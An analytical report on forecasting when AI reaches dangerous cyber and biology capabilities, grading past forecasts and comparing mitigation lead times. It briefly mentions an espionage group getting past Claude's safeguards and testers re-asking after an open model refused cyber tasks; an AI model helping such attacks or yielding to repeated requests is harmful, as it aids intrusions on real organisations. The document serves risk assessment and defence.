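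By May 2026, eight months after Sonnet 4.5, Claude Mythos Preview had scored full marks on AISI's six longest tasks. If that counts as an eight-hour horizon, the slower estimate was off by 31 months and the faster one by 15. To finish by then, a two-year project would have had to start in spring 2024, before developers had introduced reasoning models.

Both extrapolations clearly underestimated progress on this suite, but six tasks are too few to show much more. A model that could solve only 80% of the eight-hour tasks AISI might have written would still solve all six in a random sample about 26% of the time, and one that could solve only 60% would do so about 5% of the time.

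Mythos Preview solved each task on every attempt, but this also adds little evidence, because six tasks solved ten times each are closer to six observations than to sixty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 software tasks and found that repeated attempts give much the same information. In 83% of cases, a model either always solved a given task or always failed it, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

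Sonnet 4.5 may have been somewhat below the trend for its date, so it would also be a mistake to divide eight months by 4.9 and conclude that the doubling time is seven weeks.

Nguyen and Fithian raise a further problem with starting at 16 minutes. METR tasks that take a person two minutes are almost as hard for a model as those that take 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody has shown that AISI's cyber tasks follow the same pattern, but if they do, the first of the five doublings would require relatively little improvement and the later ones would take longer than the average suggests.

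### Exponential and S-shaped growth

The formula assumes that growth stays exponential, and nothing grows exponentially for ever. A common alternative is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped. It rises exponentially at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling:

C(t) = K / (1 + 2^(−(t−m)/D))

K is the ceiling, m is the midpoint (the date when capability reaches half the ceiling), and D is the doubling time at the start. Long before the midpoint, the power of two in the denominator is much larger than the 1 beside it, so C(t) ≈ K × 2^((t−m)/D), which is an ordinary exponential.

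Early data therefore determine the doubling time, D, but not the ceiling, K. A curve with twice the ceiling and a midpoint one doubling time later passes through almost the same early points. The logistic falls below the exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached, so it is 1% lower at 1% of the ceiling, 10% lower at 10%, and 50% lower at the midpoint. Measurement error easily hides the first two gaps. METR (2026) estimated a 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 with an upper bound 2.3 times the central estimate, even after doubling the number of long tasks in its suite. With measurements this rough, a bend may not be visible until capability has reached a substantial share of the ceiling.

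The effect of a ceiling on timing depends on where it lies relative to the threshold. If the ceiling K is above the threshold C*, logistic growth reaches the threshold later than exponential growth by D × log₂(1/(1 − C*/K)), where D is the doubling time. A ceiling ten times the threshold adds only about a seventh of a doubling time, or five weeks if D is 8 months. A ceiling twice the threshold adds one doubling time, and a ceiling only 10% above it adds 3.5. If the ceiling is below the threshold, the danger never arrives. Every exponential eventually flattens, but this changes the date much only if the flattening comes near the threshold or before it.

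Epidemics pose the same problem with much better data. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted a standard epidemic model that included a lockdown to Spain's COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020, when growth had already begun to slow. The model fit well, but the plausible futures ranged from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth, with only a 26% chance that the existing measures would produce a peak. Spain tightened its lockdown the next day, and cases peaked around 18 April. The uncertainty remained when Castro and colleagues replaced the real figures with complete, noise-free simulated data.

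The epidemic paper's percentages depend on a model of lockdowns and don't transfer to AI. Its warning about bends in the curve still applies, because a slowdown can mean that a peak is near or only that exponential growth has become slower. Epidemiologists know what stops an epidemic, but nobody knows what would stop AI progress, or at what level.

### The dispute over METR's curve

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the slowdown had begun. They fitted an S-curve to METR's 50% time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and put its midpoint at 6 June 2025. Their curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

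That comparison is weaker evidence against METR's curve than it looks. The S-curve has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues tested both curves on the data used to fit them. They also measured errors in raw time, whereas METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms. In raw time, a 10% error on a 100-minute horizon counts for more than a fivefold error on a one-minute horizon, so the newest few models dominate the score. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

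Their second model is more interesting because it includes a reason for a plateau. It treats capability as the product of two S-curves, one for basic language-model skill and one for trained reasoning. In this model, basic skill was already levelling off in late 2024, and reasoning kept overall capability rising. The reasoning curve reaches its midpoint in June 2026. The forecast matches METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless there is a new breakthrough. If breakthroughs keep coming, the same mechanism could just as well sustain exponential growth.

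Ge and colleagues concede that the data alone can't rule out either future. The conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, still presents their aim as showing how fragile the forecasts are, but its title makes a stronger claim.

The bluntest reply, the essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), shows that the next model released after the analysis landed well above the fitted S-curve. It also recalls forecasters who predicted year after year that solar installation was about to level off, or that falling birth rates were about to stabilise. The new result refutes that particular S-curve but not S-curves in general, since one with a higher ceiling would fit both the old models and the new one.

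The two-part model is harder to check. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, about two months before the predictions of the two-part model and the exponential diverge. AISI's Zero Energy results later that year don't look like a plateau, but they come from a different kind of test and don't give a time horizon.

The essay recommends Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a process will on average last about as long again as it already has, for trends whose causes nobody understands. The essay dates the AI trend from 2019, which gives an expected remainder of seven years and a 22% chance that the trend ends within two. The result depends heavily on the starting date. If the trend is dated from late 2024 with reasoning models, the period AISI used for its 4.7-month estimate, the rule gives a 57% chance of a change within two years. That change could be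 an acceleration, and AI might still reach the threshold after a slowdown. Even so, Lindy's Law gives much weaker grounds for expecting the recent fast rate to continue than for expecting AI progress as a whole to continue.

Other reanalyses suggest that the curve might bend upwards. Moss fitted four curves to METR's data: an exponential, two that turned out to accelerate, and one that levels off. They fitted the past about equally well but gave different dates for when models would reach longer horizons. For a horizon of one month, the average estimate was September 2028 with the exponential and November 2027 with the faster of the accelerating curves. For a horizon of 125 years, it was July 2032 with the exponential and December 2029 with the faster curve. The curve that levels off almost never reached either horizon. A METR researcher replied that results going back to 2019 would probably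 be fitted best by the exponential or something slightly faster. When Moss added the older models, the four curves still scored about the same.

*Think Fast* (2026) estimates time horizons for models that answer without first reasoning step by step. An exponential curve explains 87% of the variation in those horizons, compared with 82% for a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity on a definite date, and 46% for a straight line. Doubling times ranged from 246 days in mathematics and science to 387 days in language and reasoning, so the doubling time in one field is a poor predictor of the doubling time in another.

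None of these papers shows that growth has stopped, and Nguyen and Fithian say explicitly that they don't challenge the exponential trend in METR's data. The dispute undermines confidence in distant dates. The dates predicted by the exponential and the faster accelerating curve differ by ten months for a one-month horizon and by two and a half years for the longer one. The shape of the curve matters less for a threshold one or two doublings away, although a nearby ceiling would still make the estimate wrong.

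### Exponential growth bias

People who extrapolate exponential growth by eye tend to underestimate where it leads, because they treat it as closer to a straight line than it is. This is called exponential growth bias. In the best-known early experiment, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed participants a series of yearly figures that grew exponentially and asked them to predict the figure for the tenth year. The correct answer was about 22,000, and 90 percent of participants gave less than half that.

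*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, a 1978 follow-up, found that participants behaved as if they applied a constant growth rate, but with an exponent typically less than a fifth of the true one. To someone with that bias, a capability that doubles every eight months would seem to double every 40 months or more. In two years it would grow eightfold, but they would expect it to grow by about half. Starting when the capability is at 12.5% of the threshold would therefore look far too early to them.

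In *Exponential growth bias and household finance*, Stango and Zinman (2009) found the same bias outside the laboratory. People underestimated both the interest rate implied by a loan's repayments and the future value of savings. Households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less, which suggests that the bias persists when people have their own money at stake.

The 1978 study found that showing people more of the series did not improve their predictions. How the data is presented matters more. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, participants made considerably smaller errors when they saw a quantity shrink instead of grow, and about a quarter of those who saw numbers answered correctly. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment with 122 participants during the COVID-19 pandemic, found that people badly underestimated the growth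 of an epidemic on an ordinary chart, but came close to the target on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height.

METR's chart often appears on a logarithmic scale, which gives readers some protection from the bias. But the same scale turns an exponential into a straight line that anyone can extend, and it makes the early bend of an S-curve easy to miss. The experiments don't show whether extending the line is justified, because Wagenaar and Sagaria constructed their series and so knew the right answer. A participant who guessed low because most things eventually level off would have been marked wrong, even though that guess might have been sensible for a real trend.

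## How earlier forecasts of dangerous capabilities turned out

Several curves fit METR's past results about equally well but give different forecasts. Predictions made some years ago for specific dates are a different kind of evidence, because some of those dates have now passed. Some forecasters predicted test scores, others predicted what people would be able to do with a model, and a few predicted harm, such as epidemics or financial losses. A forecaster can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

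### The two-to-three-year warnings

Dario Amodei warned a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 of "extraordinarily grave threats to US national security" over the next two to three years, a period that ends in July 2026 at the latest (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023).

Amodei had research to support his warning in only one field, biology. Anthropic had found through red teaming that models could fill in some of the difficult steps towards a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated that progress two to three years ahead and saw a "substantial risk" that, without guardrails, models would fill in all the missing pieces. He said only that the company suspected something similar might be possible for cyber, chemical and nuclear misuse. By October 2024, Anthropic was saying that it had warned the previous year of real risks in all these fields.

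Amodei based his general case for rapid progress on growth in the inputs to training. He multiplied the growth in the number of chips used to train a model (two- to fivefold a year), in their speed (doubling every one to two years) and in the efficiency of the algorithms (doubling every year). The result is about sixfold to twentyfold growth a year, or about 30-fold after two years at the slow rate and 8,000-fold after three years at the fast one. The calculation doesn't show how much computing it takes to supply the missing pieces of a bioweapon, so the date was an informed guess.

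In cyber operations, the warning came true roughly on time. The espionage campaign run largely through Claude took place 26 months after the testimony, within the forecast period. A forecast of "real risks" is easy to meet, and the campaign was not a catastrophe, but intruders did use a model to attack real organisations.

The forecast was less accurate in biology, the field that Anthropic had actually studied. By July 2026 nobody had publicly shown that a model could fill in all the missing pieces, not even in Anthropic's own trials of Mythos Preview. The absence of an attack is weak evidence either way, because Amodei was describing a world without guardrails and developers have since installed some. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is a fairer test because it ran with the developers' classifiers off. It found no clear benefit to novices, but it used models from the very beginning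 of Amodei's two-to-three-year period. The biology forecast therefore looks premature, although one outcome can't refute a forecast of "substantial risk", which is a probability.

The public evidence on chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons is too thin to grade the warning there at all.

### The eighteen-month window

In October 2024, Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months, or by April 2026. This was mainly a claim about policy, and it is hard to test because no later event could show exactly when prevention stopped being possible.

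The same post did include a checkable forecast about capability. Anthropic correctly expected the next generation of models to plan over long, multi-step tasks and therefore to be more effective in cyber attacks. It announced its restricted release of Mythos Preview in the month the window closed, and the model completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company. The match in timing is less impressive because Anthropic developed the model and chose when to announce it.

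Anthropic had also predicted that governments that delayed might end up with hasty, badly designed rules. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the US government issued an export-control directive in June 2026 that suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after their release. The order was late and abrupt, which is roughly what Anthropic had warned of. That doesn't show it was badly designed, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that because the order affected it.

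### The Five Eyes statement

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published a joint warning to business leaders. They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026).

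These officials have access to secret intelligence and no AI model to sell, so their agreement carries some weight. But CyberScoop notes that they cited no classified sources or methods for their conclusion. They also named no capability, measure or date that could be used to test the forecast. CyberScoop reports a more specific prediction, that the agencies expect advanced hacking capabilities to become broadly available within the year, but the agencies' published text does not contain it.

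Events since then fit the warning. Attackers had adopted the ARTEX framework by August, and Zero Energy fell sooner than AISI had expected. Capabilities might also spread through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The US National Security Agency's *News & Highlights* (2026) records a warning on 8 September from the NSA and two partner agencies that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale.

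The Five Eyes cyber security agencies deserve only modest credit for foresight, however, because much of what they predicted had already begun. Mythos Preview was two months old, and they wrote that attackers were already using AI to move faster. They advised patching software sooner, replacing unsupported systems, limiting access and rehearsing for breaches. They acknowledged that none of this advice was new, and most of it would be sensible even if the timeline turned out to be years.

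### Forecasts of test scores

The most systematic record comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which in 2022 asked 169 specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) about threats to humanity. By 2025 it could grade 38 of the 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Both groups underestimated AI. The superforecasters had given probabilities of 9%, 7% and 20% to the scores that models later achieved in tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The specialists did better, giving 21%, 25% and 44%. AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the specialists had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. These four results are probably weaker evidence than four independent surprises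 would be, because they all stem from the same rapid improvement in language models.

The forecasters also overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected machines to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. They were also too optimistic about the cost of green hydrogen. Across all 38 questions, the typical individual forecaster did no better than assuming either that nothing would change or that current trends would continue, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen.

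A newer panel made the same mistake about AI. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI scientists, economists, people in industry and others about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The result looks less dramatic given how few problems there were. According to a reader's comment under the article, the set had only 15, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. Reaching the 2030 forecast therefore took only two more problems than the earlier models had solved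 together.

People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. In a survey of 413 forecasters for 2025, the combined predictions were about right on benchmarks, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Cybench, which measures hacking skills, was the only benchmark named as rising faster than they expected. The project's staff, who are known for expecting rapid progress, predicted Cybench scores well, but three of them overestimated progress on tests of software engineering or AI research.

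The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra graded her own forecasts from that survey in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark, except a mathematics test on which the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after she made her prediction. She said she did fine on four questions about OpenAI's risk categories, the part of the survey closest to national security. For the end of 2026, she predicted a METR time horizon of 24 hours at 50% reliability, with a one-in-five chance that it would be under 15 hours. METR's chart already showed 16 hours in the spring.

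The forecasts from 2022 were much too low, but those for 2025 were roughly right overall and sometimes too high, so these results don't support the common claim that experts always underestimate AI. The later forecasters had an easier task because they were predicting over a shorter period and had already seen how fast models were improving.

### What experts expected in biology

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's best-known study of misuse, examined how much AI would raise the risk of an epidemic. Between December 2024 and February 2025, 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again for each of 13 capabilities that language models might gain. Of the specialists, 59% had expertise in both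 biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

The median specialist put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if models could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Over ten years, those rates give a 3% and a 14% chance of at least one such epidemic. If AI let half of all non-experts make a live influenza virus, the estimate was 1.25% a year. It fell to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against attempts to bypass the safeguards and the law required gene-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders. The abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives the same 0.3%, 1.5% and 0.4%. The 0.4% estimate is for the influenza scenario, so the safeguards lowered the risk from 1.25%, not from 1.5% as TIME's report suggested.

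The median participant expected models to match the virologists only after 2030. In April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, SecureBio and the institute found that OpenAI's o3 already matched them, more than five years earlier than the median forecast. Models had probably also gained a second capability on the list, giving strong answers to long written questions about biological threats.

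Someone who learns that a model has passed the test can reasonably conclude that the test was easier than it looked, instead of multiplying the risk by five, as TIME did when it combined the two findings under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The participants had imagined a world where models passed the test by early 2026. Most of them thought this unlikely, so they may have pictured AI advancing much faster in laboratory skills as well.

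A later survey suggests that many would. After o3's result became public, the institute asked a different group of 77 biosecurity specialists, virologists and superforecasters nearly the same question about 2028, and the median answer was 0.3%, not 1.5%. Some of them may not have known about o3, and the definition also included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The group also disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

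### A forecast of uplift that was too high

The same 77 people made the clearest overestimate in the record of AI forecasts. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the laboratory trial, had asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions before the results were known. The institute asked them what share of novices would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
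|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because techniques that are routine to them seem easier than they are. Chance can't easily explain why the group with models succeeded less often than forecast. If the true success rate had been even 16%, as the superforecasters expected, a group of that size would have had so few successes less than 1% of the time. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how hard the work is. They may also have been wrong that models would roughly double the success rate, but the trial was too small to rule out a doubling.

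Three months later, the institute asked the forecasters again, and 65 answered. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They now expected 7% of novices with models to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. That is a very slow rise, and they may have overcorrected, because forecasters have often underestimated AI's test scores.

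### Warnings that came to little

In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model, saying that people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or write spam. It released the model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The company had not predicted harm by a particular date, and criminals have since used much better models for some of these purposes, so the warning was more premature than false. The 2025 State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, made a more specific forecast that an attack using deepfakes or AI agents would lead to the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations within a year. The review later graded this prediction as partly correct, noting that AI risks had reached the UN.

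US intelligence agencies made a much larger and better-documented overestimate of Soviet missile strength. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. A year after the missile test, the agencies estimated that it could have 500 such missiles in service by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the "missile gap". In September 1961, using photographs from new spy satellites, the agencies reduced their estimate of current Soviet strength to 10 to 25 launchers. The Soviet Union probably had four, far fewer than the United States.

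The analysts were right that the Soviet Union could build the missile but wrong about how many it would build, because without photographs they had to rely heavily on what its factories might produce. The Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was boasting about his missiles, and the highest estimates came from the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own. Forecasts of AI misuse have a similar weakness. Tests can show what a model makes possible, but forecasters largely have to guess how many people will try it, and some of them stand to gain from a particular answer.

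American agencies overestimated the Soviet missile build-up of the 1950s, but in 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed that their forecasts of deployment during the 1960s had mostly been too low. The missile gap is therefore not a reason to discount every alarming estimate.

### Which way the forecasts erred

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Four AI results, forecast in 2022 | All better than most forecasters expected | Too low |
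| Test scores | Models match the best virology team after 2030 | Reached by April 2025 | Too low |
| Test scores | Benchmarks in 2025 | About right overall, with Cybench higher | Small |
| Usable capability | Anthropic: real cyber risks within two to three years | Attackers used models within that time | Small |
| Usable capability | Amodei: models may fill in all the missing steps to a bioweapon by mid-2026 | Not publicly shown | Probably too high |
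| Usable capability | 27% of novices with models complete the laboratory tasks | 5.2% | Too high |
| Harm | 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic | Forecast is for 2028 | Unknown |

Forecasts of test scores have mostly been too low, while forecasts of what models let people do in biology have been too high. We would expect both errors if scores rise quickly but the physical work remains hard. In cyber operations, where doing well on a test is closer to carrying out a real attack, the main warning that gave a date was about right. Raising every forecast on the grounds that experts underestimate AI would therefore improve some predictions of test scores but make the biology predictions worse.

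It is too early to tell whether forecasts of harm were too high or too low. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and to $31 billion if it is rapid. Losses had doubled in the three years to 2025, and the same rate of growth would give about $27 billion in 2026. Because that is between the two forecasts, even the final figure may not be strong evidence of AI's effect. The panel's median expert also gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. Forecasts of human-caused epidemics are even harder to check, because ten years without one would be 97% likely if the yearly risk were 0.3% and still 86% likely if it were 1.5%.

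The pattern depends on perhaps a dozen forecasts, which are neither independent nor a fair sample. One institute collected most of the numerical ones. It invited about 1,500 specialists to its study of biological risk, which took 5 to 15 hours, and only 3% completed it. People who were already worried may have been more willing to spend that time. People rarely grade vague warnings, and organisations have little reason to revisit warnings that proved wrong, so the record probably underrepresents false alarms.

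A good record on one kind of forecast also doesn't transfer to another. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between the 2022 participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks. The most accurate forecasters on the early questions were about as divided over the chance of a catastrophe as everyone else.

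## How long mitigations take and what acting too late costs

Whether a mitigation can wait for clearer evidence depends on how long it takes to put in place. For the main mitigations, this ranges from about two weeks to about 20 years.

### Patching

To fix a software flaw, maintainers have to write a patch, and then everyone who runs the software has to install it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives an average of two weeks for writing a patch for the serious flaws that Mythos Preview had found. That average is probably too low, because it presumably counts only finished patches, and maintainers had finished 75 of the 530 that Anthropic had asked for.

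Installation usually takes longer. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers were exploiting. When the WannaCry worm struck in 2017, Microsoft had issued the relevant patch 59 days earlier, but many machines in Britain's National Health Service still lacked it, and the service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

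Some patches also pass through several organisations before users can get them. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a Linux flaw that could let an attacker take over a server without logging in. Linux kernel maintainers released a four-line fix in mid-October 2026. On 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, which package Linux for many companies, were still preparing theirs, and one researcher's scans found about 2.1 million potentially exposed servers.

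A published fix also shows attackers where to look. Google found at least one operation in which AI turned a newly released patch into a working attack with no human involved, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). A community tracker cited in Federal News Network's *Federal vulnerability management is stuck. A patch wave is coming anyway* (2026) puts the average time from disclosure to confirmed exploitation at under a day. That average covers only exploited flaws, and attackers exploit few of the flaws disclosed. A researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech outages* (2026) counted 1,363 known to have been exploited out of 100,000 disclosed in 2026. A hospital that patches those first has far less urgent work to do. But sometimes no patch exists yet. Help Net Security reports that a suspected Chinese espionage group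 used a flaw in VMware's software for more than two months before a fix was available.

Critical infrastructure takes even longer to patch, because installing a patch can interrupt the machinery, so a power station or water plant often has to wait for a planned shutdown. Federal News Network blames slow patching in the US government on the approval process, in which the officer who signs off a patch risks their career if it breaks something. In November 2026, CISA gave other federal agencies only three days to fix one exploited flaw. CISA had lost more than 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026).

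Organisations that start late can try to go faster, but rushing carries its own risks. The Indian Express' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say* reports that in October 2026 some governments took websites offline because they could not fix a flaw in the PHP programming language before hackers got to it. Security experts told The Straits Times that rushed patches, installed without full testing, were probably a major factor in the outages that November. Only one of those outages, in an internal NSA communications system, was explicitly and publicly linked to a flaw discovered by AI, so the size of the effect is unclear.

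### Replacing old systems

Some equipment is no longer supported by its maker and must be replaced. Microsoft has extended free security updates for Windows 10 until October 2027, twelve years after the system's release, because so many people still use it. Connected industrial devices can run for 20 years. Rob Joyce, a former White House cyber adviser, warned in SC Media's *AI identifying weakness is only part of challenge* that much of today's technology is outdated or unsupported, or belongs to organisations without the staff to patch it.

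Money can shorten the wait for a fix. IBM and Red Hat write fixes for old versions of open-source software that companies still run, a service backed by $5 billion and 20,000 engineers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* reports that, by the companies' own count, they had fixed over 400 flaws in Java libraries since June. The early customers include some of the world's largest banks, which gives some indication of who can afford faster fixes.

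### Biological defences and laws

The fastest vaccine on record, for COVID-19, took just under eleven months to develop and authorise. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and in December Britain authorised the first vaccine to have passed a large trial. By then, there had been about 1.5 million confirmed deaths worldwide. The previous record was about four years, for mumps, and even the COVID-19 vaccine relied on decades of earlier research.

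Governments can buy protective equipment in advance because it works against pathogens that nobody has identified yet, but they tend to let stocks run down. The United States handed out about 85 million respirator masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived.

Gene-synthesis screening is technically much easier than a vaccine, since many companies already check DNA orders voluntarily, but politics has delayed it. In April 2024 the White House published rules that would have made federally funded buyers use only companies that screen, though privately funded buyers could still have ordered from companies that don't. A year later, as the rules were due to take effect, a new administration ordered a replacement within 90 days, and that deadline passed without one. In July 2026, *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins,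 2026) still listed screening among the things governments may need to set up.

Ordinary legislation can take longer than developing a vaccine. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, and the draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those rules during the negotiations, and the law took effect in August 2024. The Commission gained powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, five years and three months after the proposal. Legislators spent part of that time deciding how to regulate a technology that had changed since the first draft.

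### Quantum-resistant encryption

Replacing today's encryption is the best example of a mitigation started long before the threat arrives. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the methods that protect most internet traffic. No such computer is publicly known to exist.

The NSA announced in 2015 that it would move to cryptography that resists quantum computers. The US standards agency, NIST, invited proposals the following year and published its first three finished standards in August 2024. The US government aims to complete most of the change by 2035, about 20 years after the NSA's announcement. A 2024 White House estimate put the cost to civilian agencies at about $7.1 billion.

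Migration is urgent because an adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later with a quantum computer. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as an inequality. If data must stay secret for X years, migration takes Y years, and the quantum computer arrives in Z years, some secrets will leak whenever X + Y > Z. For example, if data must stay secret for ten years and migration takes ten years, work should start 20 years before the computer exists. The ordinary start-date calculation doesn't include X, which is added here because the harm begins before the computer arrives.

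The slow process had drawbacks, but it gave researchers time to find flaws in the candidates. In 2022 they broke SIKE, one of those remaining, in about an hour on an ordinary computer, before it became a standard. Meanwhile, the threat came to be expected sooner. In 2019 researchers estimated that breaking a common form of encryption would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. By 2025 one of those researchers had lowered the estimate to under a million.

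Governments could start this early because they knew exactly what would break and had a specific replacement in mind. Nothing like Shor's proof shows which level of AI capability will give a novice a working pathogen. The example therefore supports starting early on measures with long lead times, but it doesn't help determine when AI will make them necessary.

### The adaptation buffer

When one developer reaches a dangerous capability, most attackers don't yet have it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the period before it spreads an "adaptation buffer". During this period, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

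Toner points out that training the world's best model gets more expensive every year, while reproducing any fixed level of capability gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in someone's home only a couple of years later. Keeping a dangerous capability out of circulation permanently would therefore mean monitoring more and more people, as the equipment they need shrinks. Toner thinks this would be oppressive and ineffective, and she argues against the lasting controls on chips and model weights proposed by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. She does support controls that delay the spread for a while.

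If a defence has a lead time of L months, the buffer lasts B months, and work starts s months before the first model has the capability, the defence will be ready in time when

L ≤ s + B

Of Toner's two ways of gaining time, delaying open release increases B and forecasting a capability earlier increases s. She wrote that the forecast for models that help novices make known pathogens was already clear enough to start acting on.

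The buffer could still fail. Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer at all, or several threats might arrive together. Even while the buffer lasts, people can misuse controlled models, as the espionage group that got past Claude's safeguards in 2025 did.

### How long the buffer is now

In July 2026, AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber operations. It matched each open model with the closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released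 the previous November. This gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

The new figure comes from only two open models, and its range is wide enough to overlap with the old one. AISI measured how quickly open models had caught up with systems released before the big improvement of April 2026, and says that this doesn't predict how soon they will match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. It may have slightly overestimated the lag, though, because it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models. Safeguards hardly slowed the testers, who simply asked again when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task. A full attempt at a cyber range cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Opus 4.6.

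Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI on 16 July, shows how much the length of the buffer depends on the measure. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But Kimi K3 reached only step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. On a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, the strongest models gained full control an average of 20 times, and Kimi K3 never did. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the model's weights.

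A buffer of four to seven months can be compared with the lead times:

| Mitigation | Lead time | Fits in 4 to 7 months? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a patch for a serious open-source flaw | About two weeks on average | Yes |
| Installing patches | About 55 days for half of them | Partly, since many take far longer |
| Replacing unsupported systems | Years | No |
| Vaccine for a new virus | 11 months at the fastest | No |
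| Mandatory gene-synthesis screening in the US | More than two years so far | No |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Five years and three months | No |
| Quantum-resistant encryption in US agencies | About 20 years | No |

The biological measures are here just to give a sense of scale, because AISI tested only cyber skills and warns against applying its estimate to other fields. Nobody has published a comparable lag for biology.

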